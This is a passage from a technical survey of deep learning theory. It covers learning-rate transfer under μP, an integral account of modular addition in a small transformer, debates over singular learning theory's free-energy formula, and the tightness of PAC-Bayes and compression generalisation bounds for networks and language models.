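Such rules have been most useful in practice for choosing learning rates. Trying many learning rates on a very large model is too expensive. With μP, the best learning rate stays roughly constant as the width grows, so engineers can find it on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) showed that the best rate converges as the width grows. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), this was the first formal proof of transfer across widths, and it covers networks without non-linear functions such as ReLU.

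The method works in practice even though real training violates the assumptions behind it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists three such assumptions. The derivation holds the number of training steps fixed as the width goes to infinity, but real runs take far more steps than the model has dimensions. It also holds the dataset fixed, but developers usually give larger models more data. Finally, it assumes that weight updates line up fully with the activations they act on, which never happens in real training.

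To find out why transfer works anyway, Kalra and Barkeshli compared μP with the standard method for GPT-style models, testing all 16 combinations of the four differences between them. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token of text into a vector. The standard method reduces every layer's learning rate in proportion to 1/d. Hidden layers need this reduction because each of their neurons adds up d inputs, whose changes would otherwise accumulate. The embedding layer only looks up a vector, without summing over d inputs. Making a model 16 times wider under the standard method therefore cuts this layer's learning rate by an unnecessary factor of 16, and training becomes unstable.

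When Kalra and Barkeshli changed only this learning rate, the standard method transferred about as well as μP. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that large language models follow the infinite-width limit in other respects. It mostly confirms one simple argument about how updates add up.

Transfer may also weaken over a long training run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that weight decay made the loss easier to predict across widths. But when the amount of data grew with the model, weight decay also made the loss more sensitive to errors in the chosen learning rate.

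### Reading a layer as an integral

A limit can also explain how a particular small network works. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that correctly adds every pair of numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier research had found that such networks place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and repeat this for a few frequencies. But nobody had explained how the ReLU neurons combined the angles.

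Let A and B be the angles of the two inputs at one frequency, and C the angle of a possible answer. Before the ReLU layer, the network averages the points at A and B. The result points in the direction (A + B)/2. The neurons then have to double this angle to obtain A + B. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron has its own phase φ, an offset added to the angle it reads, and that its output weights use almost exactly twice that phase. A sum over many such neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

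∫ ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) · cos(C + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(A + B − C)

The integral over the full circle is largest when C = A + B, which is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, and the sizes of its weights set the rectangle's width.

Yip and colleagues measured the error in the main part of this sum at 3% to 5% for the network's four frequencies. At one frequency, the phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. With equal weights, 116 evenly spaced phases would give an error below 0.1%, while 116 random phases would give an error of about 26%. The integral's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how training arranges the neurons, as well as on how many there are.

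The researchers also derived a guaranteed bound on the error that they could calculate from the weights without running every input. The bound ranged from 48% to 70%, which is 11 to 16 times the true error. It is below 100%, so it is not vacuous, but a proven bound can be far above the true error even when the explanation is nearly right.

At first, the integral did not fully account for the output. When A and B are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to zero and the signal should almost disappear, but the real network's outputs did not weaken this much. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller component at twice the main frequency in most neurons, which strengthens the correct answer in these cases.

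They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the integral's errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies. The explanation therefore fits many, but not all, of the trained networks well.

### Which quantities converge first?

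Simon and colleagues argue that limits can explain finite networks just as the ideal gas law, derived for infinitely many particles, describes real gases. They suggest that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, and call this the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, finite size saves money and computation but usually makes performance worse. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size gave a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

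Lee and colleagues found one case where a network of intermediate width performed best, but that network used NTK scaling, so a wide network that learns features might do better still. The hypothesis is also still imprecise and doesn't give the width at which any particular quantity settles.

In the experiments so far, quantities that average over many neurons are the first to stop changing as networks get wider, especially early in training. These include the best learning rate, the early loss and, for wide enough networks, the predictions on individual test examples. The loss late in training on a hard task stops changing only at much greater widths. Vyas and colleagues found that attention patterns and the similarities between activations kept their general form across widths even after the losses had begun to differ.

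When Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the loss on those images kept changing with width up to the widest networks they could train, but the differences in test performance between widths shrank towards zero.

An individual neuron's role may stay random however wide the layer is. In mean-field theories, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, and only the distribution converges as the layer widens. The modular-addition networks show similar randomness in their algorithms. Most of the 151 networks used three to five frequencies, but the choice of frequencies was spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. The integral explains how a group of neurons uses its frequency, but identifying that frequency requires examining the trained weights.

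## Does singular learning theory's large-data formula hold for real training?

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, keeps the network fixed and lets the number of training examples, n, go to infinity, whereas infinite-width theory lets the network's layers grow. Its main formula predicts which solution a learner prefers with a given amount of data, and researchers use it to explain why networks sometimes switch abruptly from one solution to another. But the formula leaves one term unspecified, and that term can considerably change the value of n at which a switch is predicted. The formula also describes an idealised Bayesian learner, not gradient descent.

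### The free energy of a solution

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over all possible weights w, and shifts probability towards weights that fit the data. The result is the posterior. If Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the n examples (the negative log-probability that the network assigns to the data), the posterior is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w))·φ(w). The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total:

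Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Integrating only over the weights near a solution gives its free energy. A solution with lower free energy has more posterior probability. A difference of 1 between two solutions means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the one with lower free energy.

Watanabe's theorem, which Levine states in full, describes how the free energy grows with n:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (r − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

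Here w₀ is the best set of weights, λ is the learning coefficient, and r is a whole number called the multiplicity. The logarithms are natural. The last term depends on the random sample but stays bounded as n grows.

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed excess loss ε falls. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using the volume of weights near w₀ whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume scales as ε^λ, with an extra logarithmic factor if r is above 1. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. It is lower at a degenerate minimum, where moving the weights in some directions has little or no effect on the loss.

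Lau and colleagues compare two losses, each with two weights: w₁² + w₂², for which λ is 1, and w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is ¼. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 0.008% of the possible weights have a loss below ε = 0.0001 under the first loss, and 19% do under the second. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first set by a factor of 10,000 but the second only by a factor of about ten. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose excess loss is at most roughly 1/n. The volume of these weights falls as n^(−λ), so minus its logarithm grows as λ log n.

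### When does the preferred solution change?

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. B gains 0.001·n from its better fit and loses 10 log n from its complexity. These amounts are equal at n ≈ 117,000, so the posterior puts more weight on A with less data and on B with more.

This calculation ignores the bounded terms, which can move the switch even when the losses and values of λ stay the same. The switch comes at about 170,000 examples if B's bounded term is 50 higher than A's, and at about 60,000 if it is 50 lower.

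A difference of 50 in the bounded term isn't extreme. Each extra weight that a solution pins to a particular value normally adds ½ to λ, so a gap of 10 in λ corresponds to 20 extra pinned weights, and a difference of 50 averages 2.5 per extra weight. At an ordinary minimum with a standard normal prior, a pinned weight of value w contributes (log h + w²)/2 to the bounded term, where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A curvature of 150 is enough for a contribution of 2.5.

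The last term stays bounded as n grows for a fixed network, but it can be larger in a network with more weights, just as λ can. At n = 10 billion, each extra pinned weight adds 11.5 to the free energy through the log n term, and a curvature of 150 adds another 2.5 through the last term.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Their network stores six features in two dimensions, and only one feature is active at a time. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon and drops the sixth, while another arranges all six as a hexagon.

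| Solution | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon constrains three more parameters than the pentagon, two weights and a bias, which adds 1.5 to the learning coefficient λ. Based on only the loss and λ, the switch from pentagon to hexagon would come at n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues also estimated part of the bounded term. A standard normal prior gives higher density to small weights, which makes this term 2.75 larger for the hexagon than for the pentagon. Including that difference moves the predicted switch to n = 601.

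They then sampled the posterior directly, with ten datasets at each n, and saw the switch between n = 600 and n = 700. So the theory can work with only a few hundred examples, but here it required a term that the general formula leaves unspecified. The estimate also omitted some parts, such as the curvature. If those parts had differed by another 3, the predicted switch would have moved to about n = 765.

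Chen and colleagues say that it may be difficult to determine from theory alone whether an asymptotic formula is valid in a given range of n. They trust the comparison less below n = 400, where their method of classifying the samples also became unreliable.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables, but real networks have millions of weights. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ near the trained weights w* with the formula

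λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The average is over weights sampled near w* from a version of the posterior that reduces the data's influence by a factor of log n. The usual sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient steps on small batches of data, adds random noise to each step and gently pulls the weights back towards w*. If the loss barely rises as the weights move away from w*, the estimate is low.

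Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row with no ReLU in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the network's solutions are highly degenerate. A 2024 formula by Miki Aoyagi gives their smallest learning coefficient exactly. The estimates were close to the formula's values for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

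However, the formula gives only a lower bound for the weights that Lau and colleagues tested, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local*. They built a stricter benchmark from weights whose exact coefficient, λ, they could calculate. Each of the five samplers they compared could give accurate average estimates at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. It also consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions. RMSPropSGLD, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings and better at ranking solutions by their true λ, though it overestimated λ at less degenerate ones.

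No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. Standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. Watanabe's guarantee for the estimator doesn't cover their experiments either, because it assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region.

Even a perfect sampler measures something slightly different from λ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) distinguishes the asymptotic coefficient from the quantity an estimator targets at a finite temperature 1/β. For the loss w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, λ is ½ and the multiplicity is 2. Ignoring noise in the data, exact sampling would give 0.36 at n = 1,000 and 0.42 at n = 1 million, and would come within 1% of ½ only at about n = 10⁸⁸. The error comes from the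 log log n term and matters much less when λ is in the thousands and the multiplicity is small.

### From known networks to language models

For most trained networks, nobody knows the true coefficient, so researchers compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. The training loss couldn't be used to tell most of the runs apart because it reached zero in them.

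Hitchcock and Hoogland cite work from 2025 that tracked the estimated coefficient during the training of language models with up to 100 million parameters. Changes in the estimate coincided with changes in what a model could do. To see how much the choice of sampler matters for language models, Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated coefficients for individual attention heads in a four-layer model. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without warning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that SGLD needed tuning to be numerically stable.

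Two papers from January 2026 rely on the formula itself. *Patterning* uses the learning coefficient to explain which algorithm the posterior favours when several have the same loss. When the losses are equal, the nL terms cancel but the bounded terms remain. If the simpler algorithm has a coefficient lower by 0.5 and a bounded term higher by 5, the posterior favours it only when n exceeds e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the formula to agents that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses out on. The paper acknowledges that the prior's constant contribution can matter a great deal when n is small, but leaves it out of the analysis.

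*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the expansion to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. The formula naturally describes a choice between the memorising solution and the generalising one, but researchers would again need the bounded terms to predict when the choice changes.

### Skalse's criticism

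In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits usually generalises well, while a polynomial with as many parameters would not. Skalse's explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. On this view, generalisation depends on the map from weights to functions and on the prior, and the theory abstracts away from both. Skalse added that classical learning theory already explains generalisation from unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks generalise from limited data.

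Skalse argued that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function, using the example of a learner that fits polynomials of up to degree four with 15 weights. One weight gives the constant term, a product of two weights gives the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Given the single data point (1, 1), the constant function 1 seems the simplest fit, but Skalse claimed that a more complex solution has the lowest learning coefficient.

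A direct calculation doesn't support this claim. Fixing a polynomial's five coefficients removes five degrees of freedom from the 15 weights, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial that passes through the point. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. But the claim holds for a slightly different example. If the coefficient of x⁴ is 1 + θ³, where θ is a weight, then θ can vary widely around zero with little effect on the function. That makes λ 1/3 lower for x⁴ than for the constant.

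Daniel Murfet, one of the theory's leading proponents, accepted that such models exist. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, provided that the large-data limit is appropriate in practice, but agreed that existing results were far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Murfet saw the theory's value in explaining sudden changes in a network's structure, and Skalse also thought it promising for that. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, considered the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed, but replied that this correlation is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from the theory.

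Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the learning coefficient does depend on the prior and on the map from weights to functions. Foré also pointed out that the theory gives a definite result about generalisation, since a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data approaches λ/n.

Foré is right about the definition, but priors that are positive everywhere can lead to different choices at finite n even though they give the same λ. In the approximation Chen and colleagues used, halving the prior's standard deviation would quadruple the hexagon's extra penalty. The switch would then move from n = 601 to about n = 1,040, although neither the losses nor the learning coefficients would change.

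### Too many dimensions for the limit?

In 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob replied to Skalse that realistic datasets seemed large enough to reveal approximate singularities. By 2025 Vaintrob was more sceptical, calling the theorem "true but boring" for realistic models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theorem keeps the number of parameters fixed while the dataset grows, but real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the guarantee needs exponentially many examples.

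Vaintrob also objects that the theorem needs exact degeneracy, which a tiny change in the loss can destroy. For the loss w⁴, the coefficient λ is ¼. Adding 0.001·w² raises λ to ½, but the added term has little effect until n reaches about a million. With less data, the learner behaves as if λ were still ¼, so the exact value, ½, would be the wrong one to use.

One of Vaintrob's two main examples is modular addition with a squared-error loss, where experiments confirm a mean-field theory's prediction of the free energy. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are an independent sample from a fixed distribution, and the leading term of the free energy is a numerical integral over that distribution. Singular learning theory instead predicts a rational number from the shape of the loss around a single solution.

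The other example approximates a weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory works well if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are much larger. But in trained networks, the i-th largest value falls roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With 4,096 values and α = 0.4, the middle one is 4.7% of the largest and the smallest is 3.6%, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, but omits most of the calculation.

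Vaintrob still values the experiments because the estimator measures how the loss responds to random disturbance, which can be informative even where the singular expansion fails. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) notes that with finite data, a posterior spreads over many weights even if the model has no singularities. Finding a broad region of good weights is therefore weak evidence for the theory's explanation of why that region exists.

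The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A defender of the theory wrote that applied mathematicians use such expansions successfully all the time, and that only experiments can show where one is valid. Another commenter replied that theoretical calculations could also help show this, and guessed that networks trained by Bayesian learning usually start to generalise at dataset sizes where the supposedly minor terms are still larger than the leading ones. Neither commenter gave numbers for a large network.

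### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Everything so far concerns Bayesian learners. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Skalse, who criticises the theory on other grounds, thinks gradient descent is similar enough to Bayesian sampling that the difference is not a serious objection. Vaintrob thinks the difference matters much more than many people realise, and points out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers even though a solution that generalises is available.

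Chen and colleagues trained their six-feature network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, often starting near a square solution, which represents only four features. The loss stayed level for long stretches, which matched solutions they had already classified, and then dropped suddenly. At each drop, the estimated learning coefficient rose. Training therefore moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when n grows.

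The dates agree less well. In the table below, a "guess" means the network always outputs the average value, 1/12, for one feature it doesn't represent. The first two predictions are from Chen and colleagues, and the third follows from their figures.

| Switch | Predicted n for the posterior | Seen in training with n = 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Square with a guess to pentagon | 380 | Yes |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 601 | No |
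| Pentagon to pentagon with a guess | about 1,600 | Yes |

At n = 1,000, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, but no training run made that switch. It also gives odds of about 30 to 1 for the plain pentagon over the pentagon with a guess, but some runs moved to the version with a guess. Chen and colleagues suggest that a switch may be very unlikely at any single training step, for example if a region of high loss lies between the two solutions. They hypothesise only that each switch seen in training has a counterpart in the posterior at some n, which needn't be the size of the training set. Their analysis supported this for most of the switches they saw, but was inconclusive for two whose counterparts would occur at low n.

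The ResNet18 results also show that the posterior alone cannot explain which solutions gradient descent finds. The posterior depends on the data, the prior and the network, but not on the learning rate or the batch size, yet changing either of these two settings changed the estimated learning coefficient of the solution.

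## Do generalisation bounds say anything about trained networks?

Singular learning theory describes how a learner behaves as the amount of data grows. A generalisation bound applies to a particular number of training examples, n. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it as an inequality that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those examples:

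true error ≤ training error + ε(n, δ)

The true error is the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the true error and the training error, and ε is an upper limit on this gap.

Classical theory derives ε from capacity, the variety of functions an architecture can compute. The usual measure is the VC dimension V, the size of the largest set of inputs that the architecture can label in every possible way as its weights vary. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is at most about √(V/n). For any fixed architecture, this bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

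Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 600 hidden neurons and 471,000 parameters to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. It misclassified 0.1% of its 55,000 training images and 1.8% of new ones, a gap of under two percentage points. The best known upper limit on this network's VC dimension is 26 million, which bounds the gap at √(26,000,000/55,000), or about 2,200%. A sharper estimate wouldn't help much, because the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, and 471,000 still gives 290%. Even with that lower figure, it would take 47 million images to bring the bound down to 10%.

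### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the idea that networks generalise because their real capacity is much smaller than their parameter count. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters still fitted all 50,000 training images perfectly, but its test accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the training images perfectly and reached 86% test accuracy.

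The gap was 14 points in one case and 90 in the other. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has to hold in both cases, so it can't be below about 90 points even for the network that learned the true labels. Standard precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either, since weight decay and random cropping of the images raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 86% to 89%.

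*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the reply that training effectively searches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can compute. If so, training error on the random labels should have been high, and it wasn't. A useful bound has to depend on the data or on the solution that training found.

### Pricing the solution instead of the architecture

Dziugaite and Roy did this with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a random collection of networks. Their procedure has four steps.

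1. Before training, choose a prior P over the weights. They used a normal distribution centred on the network's random starting weights.
2. Train the network, then replace each weight with a normal distribution around its trained value. Together these form a distribution Q, and the network draws fresh weights from Q each time it runs.
3. Adjust the centres and spreads of Q by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible. Wider spreads bring Q closer to P but raise the training error.
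4. Insert the result into the PAC-Bayes theorem.

The theorem limits the true error e of the randomised network, given its training error ê:

ê·ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê)·ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the network with 471,000 parameters it was 5,144 nats, or 0.011 per parameter, so most weights could vary almost as freely as before training. With small corrections, the right-hand side is 0.094. The randomised network's training error was 2.8%, and solving for e gives 16.1%.

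| Network | Parameters | KL (nats) | Test error of randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two layers of 1,200 | 2.4 million | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | 135% |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They are about five times the measured error, but they distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones, which no capacity bound can do.

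Part of the looseness comes from the choice of inequality. A simpler square-root version of the theorem would give 24.5% for the first network. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several such inequalities for language models used in safety oversight and also finds that the choice makes a measurable difference.

A test set gives a better bound on this network's error. With 10,000 held-out images, Dziugaite and Roy could certify an error rate of at most about 2.3% for the original network, without randomising its weights. But Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) point out that a test-set bound explains almost nothing, because it depends on every detail of the trained weights. PAC-Bayes bounds are most interesting as evidence about why a network generalises.

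### When uniform convergence fails

The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised copy of the trained network, and extending such results to the original network has proved difficult. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, traced the difficulty to uniform convergence, the technique behind most generalisation bounds. This technique bounds the largest gap between training error and true error across a class of networks. Theorists can tighten the bound by shrinking the class, and the smallest useful class contains only the networks that training produces.

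Nagarajan and Kolter built a linear classifier for which even this class is too large. Each input has a few coordinates that determine its label and very many that are pure noise. After one step of gradient descent, the informative coordinates add 4 to the score for the correct label. The noise adds another 32 on a training example, because the classifier has memorised it, but roughly zero on a new example. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the error on new examples is about 0.004%.

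If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the score for the correct label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound must hold for nearly all datasets and all the classifiers they produce at once, and it can't exclude a different bad dataset for each classifier. It therefore has to allow a gap of nearly 100%.

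Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which learned to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 examples, but it always misclassified a matching bad dataset. Their argument also covers PAC-Bayes bounds in these settings. In the linear example, deleting the weights on the noise coordinates leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but no such bound extends to the original. They conjecture that compressing or randomising a real network may work similarly, by suppressing memorised noise.

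They also tested published bounds based on the size of the weights. For five-layer networks trained on images of digits with a batch size of one, ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly five. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. The researchers don't rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

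### Compressing language models

Compression gives a simpler route to a number. For one model chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true loss exceeds the training loss by a given amount. To cover every model that training might choose, divide the permitted failure probability δ among them, giving a model that compresses to C bits a share proportional to 2^(−C). Apart from a small term for encoding the file's length, this gives

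true loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where Δ is the range of the loss. For a gap of at most ten percentage points with 55,000 images, the model must fit into about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Stored at 32 bits per parameter, the digit network takes up 15 million bits.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) applied this to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits per token. Because a language model's loss has no upper limit, they mixed its predictions with a small amount of random guessing to make Δ finite. They also trained a compressed version of the model, restricted so that a short file can describe it. The bound was 12.12 bits for the compressed model and a vacuous 70.76 for the ordinary one. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its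 measured loss was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary model.

These bounds count each document as one example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which makes n far larger and means the model can be compressed much less. Storing an ordinary GPT-2 small at lower precision was enough for a bound of 7.61 bits. For LLaMA2-7B, stored at two bits per weight, the bound was 4.28 bits. However, the guarantee is narrower. It concerns the loss if someone kept the contexts in the dataset and redrew only the token after each one, so it doesn't cover new contexts.

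Beating random guessing on text is easy. In the same paper, a table of token frequencies that ignores context gets a bound of 11.3 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts learned features instead of parameters and reports a non-vacuous bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small, which is weaker than the frequency table's.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced the square root with a sharper inequality that uses the variation in the loss. Its largest term is proportional to the number of stored bits per training token. Their models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. In their worked example, which uses three bits per parameter, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats,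 so the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for random guessing.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode a model as a record of its training instead of storing its parameters. A student model generates possible training samples from a known random seed, and a teacher model picks which one the student trains on. Recording the teacher's choices is enough to rebuild the student, and each choice takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. The total is about one bit per parameter for compute-optimal models. In the example from Finzi and colleagues, going from three bits per parameter to one would cut the largest term from 1.2 nats to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. These bounds apply to the student, not to the teacher it closely imitates.

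### What the guarantees cover

| Network covered | Quantity | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network with randomised weights | error on new images | 16.1% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | loss on new documents | 12.12 bits | 15.62 bits |
| GPT-2 small, low precision | loss on redrawn tokens | 7.61 bits | 15.62 bits |
| LLaMA2-7B, two bits per weight | loss on redrawn tokens | 4.28 bits | 14.97 bits |
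| Typical compute-optimal model, three bits per weight | loss on redrawn tokens | about 5.5 bits | 15.6 bits |

None of these networks is exactly the one that training produced. Bazinet and colleagues certify the original network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate that already has a good bound. If the surrogate's error is at most 10%, and the two networks disagree on at most 3% of inputs, then the original's error is at most 13%. Measuring disagreement requires extra data, but the data can be unlabelled. They tested the method on image networks and on language models that classify product reviews. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) also uses a surrogate to bound the deployed network's error. Its surrogate is a nearest-neighbour rule applied to the network's internal representation.

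Another option is to apply the bound to something smaller than the network. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of an optimised prompt. If all prompts are equally likely in advance, specifying a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only 216 nats. With 100 examples, that still allows a gap of 104% between training and test error, so the paper uses priors that favour plausible prompts.

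All these bounds limit the average loss on inputs from the same source as the training data. Suppose a language model fails completely after a phrase that appears once in a million tokens, adding 20 bits of loss each time. Its average loss rises by 0.00002 bits, which is far too small an increase for any of these bounds to rule out. The guarantee no longer applies if an adversary supplies the phrase, or if users write about different topics from those in the training text.

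### Can a loose bound still rank networks?

Theorists often reply that a bound can be numerically useless and still show which of two networks will generalise better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested this on more than 10,000 image networks. The researchers varied seven settings, including width, depth and learning rate, and trained every network to about the same training loss. They checked whether 40 measures, many of them taken from bounds, ranked the networks correctly by how well they generalised. The percentages below are derived from the paper's rank correlations.

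| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | 23% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 65% |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 74% |
| True gap plus noise of two points | 0.71 | 86% |

Sharpness here reflects how small a change to the weights can push the training error above 10%. The spectral bound, which grows with how strongly each layer can stretch its input, tended to be larger for networks with smaller generalisation gaps. The same was true of the VC dimension when only depth varied, because it grows with depth and deeper networks had smaller gaps.

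Dziugaite and colleagues objected to averaging because it hides failures, and a theory should work in all the conditions it claims to cover. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For every measure, they found some change to the training set-up whose effect it always predicted in the wrong direction. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more data, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures did so in many conditions. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

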